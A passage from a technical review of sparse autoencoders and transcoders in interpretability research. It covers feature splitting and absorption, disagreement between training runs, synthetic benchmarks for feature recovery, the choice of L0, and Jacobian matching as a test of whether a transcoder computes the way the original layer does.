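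The threshold of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the similar latents also lowered the error, so the two groups overlap in their effect. Adding latents raises L0, which could improve reconstruction by itself. But most of the similar latents raised L0 and made reconstruction worse, so the novel ones must have supplied something the narrow dictionary lacked. This is good evidence that the narrow dictionary was incomplete, not just less specific.

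The similar latents had to replace their counterparts, not be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked each pair of latents above the similarity threshold and swapped whole linked groups, which lowered L0 on average. By adding novel latents and then swapping similar ones, they moved gradually from 768 latents to 12,288. Some swaps were ordinary splits. For example, a weekday latent in the narrowest dictionary corresponds to latents for individual days in the dictionary with 49,152 latents. But some latents in wider dictionaries were close to several latents in the narrower one, as a "blue square" latent would be to "blue" and "square".

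### Decomposing latents with a second dictionary

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder of a GPT-2 sparse autoencoder, which has 49,152 directions, one for each latent. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

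Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The entries in the dictionary of parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width. Leask and colleagues concluded that many latents in wide dictionaries are combinations of latents in narrower ones.

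However, the second dictionary explained only 55 percent of the variance in the latent directions. The remaining 45 percent could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Latents might also share directions because, as Bricken and colleagues proposed for their clusters, features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. The Einstein latent may share a direction with latents for other German topics because they all make German names more likely, even if the model has a separate feature for Einstein. The experiment shows that the latents have common parts, but not that the model computes with those parts.

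Leask and colleagues inferred that no single dictionary width gives canonical units, because narrow dictionaries miss information and wide ones contain combinations of features. They studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they were unsure whether canonical units exist. Still, their evidence counts against the idea that widening a standard sparse autoencoder will make it converge on such units, because the sparsity penalty still favors combinations.

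### Absorption

The same penalty can keep a latent that seems to match a feature from activating on some examples where the feature is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained a four-latent dictionary on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the dictionary recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that one feature, active on 5 percent of examples, appeared only with another, active on 25 percent. The common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two directions.

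As with the blue square, one latent at strength $\sqrt2$ replaces two at strength 1. The common feature's latent no longer activates on a fifth of the examples where its feature is present. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. No measure of reconstruction can detect it, because the reconstruction is still perfect.

The researchers found a real case in a Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on the word "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but was about five times as active. Switching it off made the model worse at naming the word's first letter, but had little effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The model was therefore using the "starts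 with S" feature on "short", even though the main latent for that feature was off.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 35 percent in the broader comparison. Chanin and colleagues think their measure is an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and a single other latent takes over. Making the dictionary narrower doesn't solve the problem, because a dictionary with fewer latents than features can merge correlated features into one latent, which is called hedging. Some researchers have responded by building the hierarchy into the dictionary, as in *Tree SAE* (2026).

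These measurements come from the residual stream, but the cause is a sparsity penalty combined with features that imply one another, and neither is specific to the residual stream. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives both splitting and absorption from the objective. A dictionary trained on an MLP layer that writes general and specific features should therefore be vulnerable to these problems too. Spelling may be a poor test of this, though, because the token's embedding may already supply the first letter.

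### Do different training runs agree?

Researchers choose a dictionary's width, so the learned features will unsurprisingly depend somewhat on width. The random seed that sets the initial weights should matter much less if there is one set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this mainly on MLP layers. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

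Dictionaries with about 131,000 latents for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their latents. Dictionaries with 32,768 latents for the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 percent of each one's latents still appeared in none of the others. Together, the nine contained roughly 103,000 of these unshared latents, more than three times the number of latents in a single dictionary.

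Latents that appeared in only one run were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar latent in another run had an unrelated meaning. Agreement between runs rose with longer training but fell as the dictionaries got wider. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their MLP dictionaries, but the test they used wasn't designed for MLPs.

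Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found much better agreement, with an average cosine similarity of 0.80 between matched latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. This figure isn't directly comparable with a percentage of shared latents. The average similarity was also much higher for the most frequently active group of latents (0.96) than for the rarest (0.51).

Two runs can learn different latents without either missing a feature. Suppose a feature can point in any direction in a plane. Three latents at 120 degrees to one another can reconstruct it exactly, because every vector in the plane is a positive combination of two of them. Another run might learn three latents rotated by 60 degrees. The closest pairs would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so the runs would share no latents, although both capture everything in the plane. Bhalla and colleagues make the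 same point about curved features, which several sets of latents can cover equally well.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation. They trained 96 dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on GPT-2's residual stream. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent of them. With ten times as much training, the unstable share leveled off at about 8 percent. The unstable latents had little effect on reconstruction or predictions, and many responded to punctuation or fragments of words.

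These latents did not recur individually, but the subspace they spanned did recur. The main directions of the unstable latents from one run accounted well for the unstable latents from other runs. An artificial example shows how this can happen. When 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane, dictionaries recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

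The subspace of the unstable latents is so large that agreement on it is weak evidence about which features it contains. Its effective rank was about 60 percent of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that their mechanism may not explain every unstable latent. The mechanism could apply to MLP layers too, but the much lower agreement that Paulo and Belrose found there may have other causes, including greater width and a stricter definition of a match. Massive activations also cause disagreement in the residual stream.

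Two runs that find similar latents may still use them differently. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compared dictionaries for layer 12 of Pythia-160M with 40 latents active on each token. Matched latents had an average similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between the sets of active latents was only 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 were shared. The paper also proves that dictionaries and activations must nearly agree if reconstruction is accurate, latents that occur together are distinct enough, and latents occur in enough different combinations. The last condition is unavoidable because no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

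Perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that a list of features was right, either. Absorption lowers the training loss, so every run could learn a latent with the same gap.

### Complete at what level of detail?

One response to these results is that completeness is undefined. The percentage of features found can't be calculated without a total, and the total changes with the dictionary's width, sparsity penalty and seed. Paulo and Belrose come close to this view when they describe a dictionary as a useful decomposition rather than an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

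But researchers can show that a dictionary is missing a feature without having the full list. The 768-latent dictionary lacked a latent for "make sure", and adding one improved the reconstruction. About half of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries also recurred in almost every training run. That share fell sharply when they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the stable latents reflect something the model learned. These results are hard to explain if a list of features is purely a matter of convention.

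The alternative is to judge completeness relative to a chosen level of detail. A researcher would specify a set of distinctions, such as whether a text is in base64, and check whether a small group of latents tracks each one without gaps. By this standard, one base64 latent and three narrower ones that jointly cover the same text do equally well. A latent for words starting with S fails if it doesn't activate on "short". Adding the latent for "short" fills that gap, but the group could become very large if latents for many other words have also absorbed the feature. This approach fits Leask and colleagues' advice to try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

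The relative standard is more useful because researchers can test it. But someone must choose the distinctions, so a dictionary can pass while missing a feature nobody thought to look for. Testing only whether the latents preserve all the information would avoid that choice, but a dictionary that merely copies each neuron would pass.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes explanations that get the model's mechanism wrong from explanations that are accurate but more complicated than necessary. This distinction helps sort these failures by seriousness. If many latents approximate one curved feature well, the description is harder to understand but not false. The same is true when two runs describe a plane with different sets of latents. Nelson and colleagues argue that two dictionaries can't both be right if they imply different mechanisms. But dictionaries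 from different seeds can describe the same activations differently without implying different mechanisms, so their disagreement isn't always a contradiction.

Absorption is more serious. The latents still add up to the correct activation, but the description "active on words starting with S" is false, so a monitor that relied on that latent would miss the word "short".

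## Where the true features are known, does good reconstruction mean they were found?

A language model has no known list of features to check a dictionary against, so researchers use artificial activations built from features they choose. They pick a set of directions, add up a few at a time to make each activation, and train a dictionary on the activations alone. Then they compare the dictionary's latents with the original directions.

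The usual score for a true feature is its cosine similarity with the nearest latent. If $w_i$ is the feature's direction and $d_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, all of length 1, the score is

$$r_i = \max_j\; d_j \cdot w_i.$$

Researchers report either the average score or the share of features that score above a cut-off, such as 0.8. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 still has 36 percent of its squared length orthogonal to the feature. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it by chance alone.

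Under this score, one latent that lies between two similar features can count as finding both. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) avoids this by pairing latents and features one to one. A latent with the right direction can also be active on the wrong samples, so some researchers score its activity separately. Shi and colleagues note that the two scores can peak at different values of L0, so whether a feature counts as recovered depends partly on the test.

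### Three features out of 3,200

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active on each sample. They gave every dictionary 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, to match the true number of features and the number active per sample. They compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch of samples, so the number active can vary between samples. Matryoshka dictionaries nest smaller groups of latents inside larger ones and train each group to reconstruct the activation on its own.

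When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, using a cut-off of 0.8 to count a feature as recovered. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6 samples in 100 and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

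These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent. So TopK missed more than half of the features but still found the ones that account for most of the activity in the data.

The equal-frequency result is harder to excuse, because BatchTopK explained two thirds of the variance with almost none of the right directions. This was possible because 3,200 directions crowd a 100-dimensional space. The best of 3,200 random latents has a cosine of about 0.34 with any given activation, so it can remove more than a tenth of the activation's squared length. If each later latent removed a tenth of what was left, 20 random latents would leave only about 12 percent unexplained. A one-step encoder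 can't search for combinations that well, but the example shows that low error doesn't require true features with so many latents to choose from.

### TopK and the cut-off

TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features, so the other designs must have failed in training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 active latents on every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is plausible but unproven. TopK's fixed count doesn't suit the data better than BatchTopK's variable one, since the true number of active features varied from sample to sample, typically between about 15 and 25.

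A cut-off of 0.8 could exaggerate the failure if most features scored just below it. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on a separate benchmark, SynthSAEBench, and reported average cosines, which don't depend on a cut-off. With an L0 of 20, TopK averaged 0.64, while the other three averaged 0.31 to 0.44 despite explaining 77 to 84 percent of the variance. The cut-off therefore doesn't account for the gap between reconstruction and recovery, or for TopK's lead.

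*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) used a stricter cosine cut-off of 0.95, on data in which some features appear only together with others. None of 200 training runs recovered the full dictionary, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The median feature's best match had a cosine of 0.5 to 0.7, so most features would have failed at 0.8 too. A cut-off of 0.5 would pass many of them, but a latent at 0.5 has three quarters of its squared length perpendicular to the feature. The dictionaries also had about ten times as many active latents as the data had active features, which makes good reconstruction much easier.

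### More lifelike data

Unlike the features in Korznikov and colleagues' main test, real features are not independent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial data set with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at once. They arranged 10,880 of the features in trees, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only when "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" are never active together. They also added weaker correlations between features and made some features much more common than others.

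Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. Correlations between features probably would make it harder, but their features are also likely to be more crowded than those in a real model, which makes recovery harder in their test. Crowding can be measured by finding each feature's largest cosine (ignoring sign) with any other feature, then averaging over all features. This average rises slowly as features are added and falls as dimensions are added. It is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion random features would give the same value in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The same calculation gives about 0.35 for the 3,200 features in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used, so their results may be too pessimistic.

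Recovery was still incomplete on the larger one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of five designs, each with 4,096 latents, and tested how well each latent's activity tracked its closest feature. The F1 score they used is 1 only if a latent is active on every sample that has the feature and on no others. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers had the great advantage of training on the correct labels, but their success shows that the activations contained the information that the dictionaries failed to separate.

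Matryoshka dictionaries also matched the true directions best, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. But when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark, Matryoshka dictionaries had the lowest average cosine of the four designs. The ranking evidently depends a lot on how researchers train and score the dictionaries, so neither study shows which design is best.

SynthSAEBench is easier than a real model. All its features are directions, with no circles or other curved shapes. Its rarest features are meant to be active on about one sample in 2,000, whereas a real model may have features that appear once in many millions of tokens. The benchmark's score is also an average over 4,096 matched pairs, so a dictionary could get a perfect score by finding only a quarter of the features.

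### Better reconstruction with worse features

One of the five designs replaces the one-step encoder with matching pursuit, which selects the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it reaches the allowed number of latents. This design had the best reconstruction of any on SynthSAEBench but recovered the true features poorly.

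To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the same number of features, which made the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, matching pursuit explained more variance but its latents matched the true features less well, while the other designs explained less variance. More overlap creates more combinations of wrong directions that add up to the right total, and matching pursuit searches thoroughly enough to find them.

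Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful encoder would find features the model can't access, but here the encoder used directions that were not features. A drop in FVU from a stronger encoder is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary is more complete.

### Too few active latents

Even a simple encoder can learn wrong features if researchers set L0 too low. Suppose a layer has perpendicular features for "doctor" and "hospital", each with strength 1 when active. They are active together on 40 percent of tokens, each is active alone on 10 percent, and neither is active on the rest. The dictionary has two latents but can use only one per token.

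| Latents | Error when both are active | Error for "doctor" alone | Error for "hospital" alone | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor" and "hospital" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| "doctor" and a mixture of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

When only one latent may be used, the dictionary with the true features has eight times the error of the one with a mixture, because it must leave out a feature whenever both are active. When two may be used, its error falls to zero, while the other dictionary's stays at 0.05. The training loss is therefore lower for the wrong dictionary with one latent and for the right dictionary with two.

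In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found this effect in trained dictionaries. They used five perpendicular features, with an average of two active at a time. One of them, the shared feature, tended to occur with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, the dictionary learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each picked up some of the shared feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When they made the shared feature tend not to occur with the others, those latents picked up a negative amount of it. Negative correlations are common in language, so a latent for French poetry could contain a little negative "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

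A larger test had 50 features, with about 11 active at once. With an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers who compare dictionaries by their error at a fixed L0, as most papers do, would have rejected the correct one. With an L0 of 18, the trained dictionary also learned some mixtures, but many latents stayed correct, whereas an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

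With an L0 of 11, the dictionary learned all 50 features, but these were perpendicular, so there was no superposition to undo. The result does not carry over to data with superposition. In Korznikov and colleagues' test, BatchTopK found almost none of the features even with the correct L0. The right L0 seems to be necessary to learn the right features, but not sufficient.

In a real model, the right L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how strongly latents' decoder directions overlap with arbitrary activations, since a latent that mixes many features will overlap with most activations. For layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the estimate was around 200. Dictionaries with an L0 near 200 were also the best at identifying known concepts from a few latents, which supports the estimate. Many published dictionaries have an L0 below 100, so their latents may mix features.

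There may be no single correct L0, however. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The figure of 200 also shouldn't be applied directly to an MLP layer's output, which probably has fewer active features than the residual stream.

### What the usual tests measure

Researchers who work with real models rarely rely on reconstruction alone. They also test whether people or language models can explain the latents, whether single latents identify known concepts, and whether changing latents changes the model's answers as expected. Korznikov and colleagues checked whether high scores on these tests require learned features. They trained dictionaries on the residual stream midway through Gemma 2 2B, with parts of each dictionary frozen at random values or held close to them.

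The table gives their results for BatchTopK dictionaries with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The concept test measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as a text's language or topic, where guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes latents to make the model, for example, place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept test | Editing test |
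|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Latents whose decoder directions stayed near random were also almost as easy to explain as fully trained ones. A language model predicted their activity from written explanations with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for the fully trained dictionary.

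Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries is too strong. In statistical tests across models, layers and designs, fully trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, in 21 of 30 on the concept test and in 20 of 30 on the editing test.

The baseline that came closest was also only partly random. Its decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with a feature, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A cosine of 0.6 is too low to count as recovery in the artificial tests, but it means the decoder could still learn directions that partly align with features. The encoder could also learn when each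 latent should activate, which the explanation and concept tests measure.

The completely frozen decoder is a cleaner test of learned directions, and it did much worse on reconstruction and editing. But a dictionary with random decoder directions scored 0.69 on the concept test, close to the 0.72 of full training. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept, so a good score on that test is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's features.

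This weakness also affects Korznikov and colleagues' explanation of TopK. They call its success on artificial data an artifact of the simple set-up, because partly frozen TopK dictionaries also did well on real activations. But if a dictionary's results on these tests don't reveal whether it has found the true features, they can't show that TopK fails to find them in a real model.

Chanin (2026) checked several standard tests on artificial data in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, where he could compare their scores with actual recovery. He trained 35 dictionaries on SynthSAEBench. In one test, a classifier used 16 of a dictionary's latents to identify a true feature, and its accuracy was above 99 percent for almost every dictionary. Yet the dictionaries' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The classifier test still ranked the dictionaries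 fairly well, especially on combinations of features, but its scores were so close to the maximum that they made large differences in recovery look small.

Another standard test measures how well removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading association, such as treating "male" as a sign of "doctor". A perfect dictionary, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma 2 2B, scores on some versions of this test fell as training continued. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test.

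Korznikov and colleagues did not test MLP layers or transcoders, and do not claim the same gaps would appear there. But the chance correlations come from having many latents, so a wide MLP dictionary should be prone to them too. Any study that infers completeness from these tests should compare its dictionary with a frozen one of the same width.

### A language model with known parts

Tests on artificial activations don't show how dictionaries behave on a network trained on text. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on short children's stories. The model has five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers, and its MLP layers have a known sparse structure. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the 8 most active on each token and sets the rest to zero, so its output is a sum of 8 vectors from a list of 8,192, each multiplied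 by its neuron's activation.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder for the middle layer, each with the true width of 8,192 and the true L0 of 8. The transcoder reached a normalized squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the autoencoder. But the true output vectors had an average cosine of only 0.709 with the transcoder's nearest latents, and 0.465 with the autoencoder's. The nearest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.23.

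The transcoder's advantage held when the researchers changed the number of active latents. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Active latents | Transcoder error | Transcoder cosine | Autoencoder error | Autoencoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.66 | 0.068 | 0.38 |
| 8 (true number) | 0.009 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 0.72 | 0.025 | 0.47 |

Setting L0 too low hurt recovery, as *Sparse but Wrong* would predict, but setting it too high did not. The transcoder also outperformed the autoencoder with BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, so its lead doesn't depend on copying the layer's own rule for choosing neurons. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this lead to the transcoder's harder task. An autoencoder is given only the finished sum and can use any set of vectors that adds up to it. A transcoder must also predict from the layer's input which vectors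 to use, which rules out many of those sets.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that the true features were found. Copying the layer's own weights into the transcoder would have given an error of essentially zero and a cosine of 1 for every vector. The trained latents instead reproduce about 99 percent of the output but differ substantially from the layer's own vectors, so they may also compute the output differently.

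An average of 0.709 could describe very different dictionaries. Every vector might have a match of about 0.7, in which case the dictionary would contain an approximate version of them all. Alternatively, about 62 percent might have perfect matches and the rest only chance ones, in which case the dictionary would lack more than a third of the vectors. Neurons that almost never activate can't explain much of the shortfall, because they make up only about 3.5 percent of this model's neurons. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, though. If two neurons with perpendicular output vectors always activated together at equal strength, the transcoder could do just as well with one latent for both, and that latent would have a cosine of 0.71 with each vector.

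These neurons may also not be the model's true features. They are much easier to explain than ordinary neurons. Given a written explanation, a language model predicted their activity with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. But a neuron that is easy to explain could still combine several features, or share one with other neurons. The cosine measures only how well the dictionary recovers the parts that the layer adds together, which may not be everything the model represents.

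The Sparse Transformer is still the most direct evidence here about MLP layers, because the dictionaries had to describe a real layer trained on text. The conditions were also unusually favorable, since the researchers knew the right width and L0 and the output really was a sparse sum. In an ordinary model, researchers must guess both settings and the neurons are not sparse by design, so an error of 0.01 would be even weaker evidence that a transcoder had found the layer's features.

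## Can a dictionary match the layer's output by a different mechanism?

The transcoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained on their Sparse Transformer only roughly matched the output vectors of the layer's neurons. It did worse on the input patterns that activate those neurons, with an average cosine similarity of 0.56. The transcoder's output was nearly right, but it often produced parts of that output under different conditions than the layer did.

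A researcher who reads a transcoder to learn how a model works needs it to be mechanistically faithful, meaning that it computes its output in the same way as the original layer. Neither FVU nor loss recovered measures this.

### Contents and computation

An SAE on an MLP layer's output describes only the result of the layer's computation. It can show that the output contains a direction for surnames, but not what in the input produced it. Olah argues that many flaws in such a description are tolerable, because the latents are a set of coordinates for the activations, and a poor set makes the computation hard to follow without misleading anyone about it. This slightly understates the problem, since absorption can make the description of a single latent false, but an SAE does not describe how the layer works.

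Tracing a connection from an SAE before the layer to one after it means going through the layer's neurons. For a ReLU layer, a small change in the input along a direction $d$ changes an output latent with encoder direction $e$ at the rate

$$e^\top W_{\text{out}}\, D(x)\, W_{\text{in}}\, d,$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for every other. $D(x)$ changes from token to token, so a connection measured on one token may be absent on the next.

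The connection between two transcoder latents is a fixed number computed from the weights, and only the earlier latent's activation depends on the text. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to use these connections to work out what randomly chosen latents in a GPT-2 transcoder respond to, without reading any text that activates them. One latent's connections led back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and they were right when they checked the text that activates it.

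The confirmation shows only that the transcoders' weights explain when their latents activate. It does not show that the MLP layers produce their outputs the same way, because the analysis had already replaced those layers with transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder is a second implementation of the layer, so it can match the layer's output while computing it differently.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that leaves the computing to the original layer. It jointly trains one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output. An extra term in the loss favors sparse connections between the two sets of latents, so that a given output latent depends on only a few input latents. These connections are local slopes, so they can vary with the input. There is no good quantitative comparison with transcoders yet.

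### One memorized input

Olah built a toy case in which a transcoder goes wrong and the error is easy to see. The layer computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The inputs are sparse. A coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learned latents almost identical to the layer's neurons. Olah then repeated one fixed input,

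$$p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots),$$

many times in the training data. When $p$ made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that activates on $p$ and writes $p$. The layer has no such neuron, and treats $p$ like any other input.

A latent with input weights $p$, a bias of −2 and output weights $p$ exactly matches the layer's output at $p$. The dot product there is 3, so the activation is $3 - 2 = 1$ and the latent outputs $p$. The table compares this latent, acting alone, with the layer on the first three coordinates.

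| | Original layer | Memorizing latent |
|---|---|---|
| Active units at $p$ | 3 | 1 |
| Output at (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Output at (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) |
| Output at (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Training finds this latent because of the sparsity penalty. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data and each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, then using one latent at $p$ instead of three lowers the average penalty by $2\lambda r$. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, and found that their product controlled whether memorizing latents formed. His penalty came close to counting active latents. With the ordinary penalty, which adds up activations, the transcoders learned duplicate latents and were messier.

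The shortcut causes errors on other inputs. The ordinary latents for the first three coordinates must now stay off at $p$, or the output there would double. In Olah's transcoder, they had rotated to stay off there. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3)$ is zero at $p$ and correct when $x_1$ is positive and the other two are zero. But at (1, 1, 0), three latents of this form give (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). The shortcut is worthwhile when the saving at $p$ outweighs errors like this one.

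Language models and their dictionaries are trained on text with many repeated passages, such as software licenses, so the conditions for latents that memorize passages probably exist in practice. Language models also memorize some of these passages. A latent for a license looks the same in both cases, but it is correct if the layer memorized the license and wrong if only the transcoder did.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

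Reconstruction error can't expose the memorizing latent at $p$, where the error is zero. The Jacobian, which records how the output changes with the input, can. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 0&1&0\\ 0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{latent}} = p\,p^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\ 1&1&1\\ 1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

All other entries are zero, if the slope of ReLU at zero counts as zero. Each output depends only on its own input in the layer, but on all three inputs in the memorizing latent. Flattened into vectors, the two matrices have a cosine similarity of $3/(\sqrt3 \cdot 3) \approx 0.58$.

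There is a good reason to describe a ReLU layer by its Jacobian. It is a sum over the active neurons,

$$J(x) = \sum_{i\,:\,a_i > 0} w^{\text{out}}_i \big(w^{\text{in}}_i\big)^\top,$$

with one term for each neuron's output and input weights. The weights themselves are partly arbitrary. Renumbering the neurons changes the weight matrices but not the computation, and so does doubling a neuron's input weights and bias while halving its output weights. Neither changes the Jacobian. Taken over many inputs, Jacobians also record which neurons are active together.

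Comparing Jacobians can still miss a difference in mechanism, because a Jacobian depends only on the function a layer computes. Four ReLU neurons can copy a two-dimensional input to the output by reading it along the positive and negative directions of two axes. Four different neurons can copy it equally well using axes rotated by 45 degrees. Both layers' Jacobians equal the identity almost everywhere, so comparing them would not distinguish the two layers.

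Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the transcoder's loss, which he calls Jacobian matching:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}(x) - J_{\text{TC}}(x)\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means summing the squares of all the entries. Computing this directly is very expensive. With a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each Jacobian has nearly 17 million entries for every token. But if the entries of a random vector $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

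$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|(J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}})\,v\|_2^2 = \|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2.$$

Multiplying a Jacobian by one vector takes about as much compute as another pass through the layer. In the toy case, the two Jacobians differ by 1 in six places, so the true value is 6. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 at random, the estimate is 12 when the first three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise, so it averages 6. A single draw gives a noisy estimate, but training uses many draws.

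With this penalty, the memorizing latent disappeared from Olah's transcoder, although the latents for the first three coordinates stayed slightly rotated. He describes the result as very preliminary, and he tested the penalty on a problem whose right answer was known in advance.

### Right slopes for the wrong reasons

A transcoder can learn to satisfy the new penalty without learning the mechanism. A latent with a very negative bias can be barely active, adding almost nothing to the output or the sparsity penalty, and still contribute its full slope to the Jacobian. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call a similar problem gradient masking.

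In the toy case, four such latents are enough to make the Jacobian at $p$ exactly right while keeping the memorizing latent. The first is $\mathrm{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2.999)$, which writes $-p$. The other three are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.999)$ for each of the first three coordinates, and each writes only to its own coordinate. At $p$, each new latent has an activation of 0.001 and their outputs cancel, so the total is still right. The slope of the first latent cancels the block of ones, and the slopes of the other three put the identity in its place.

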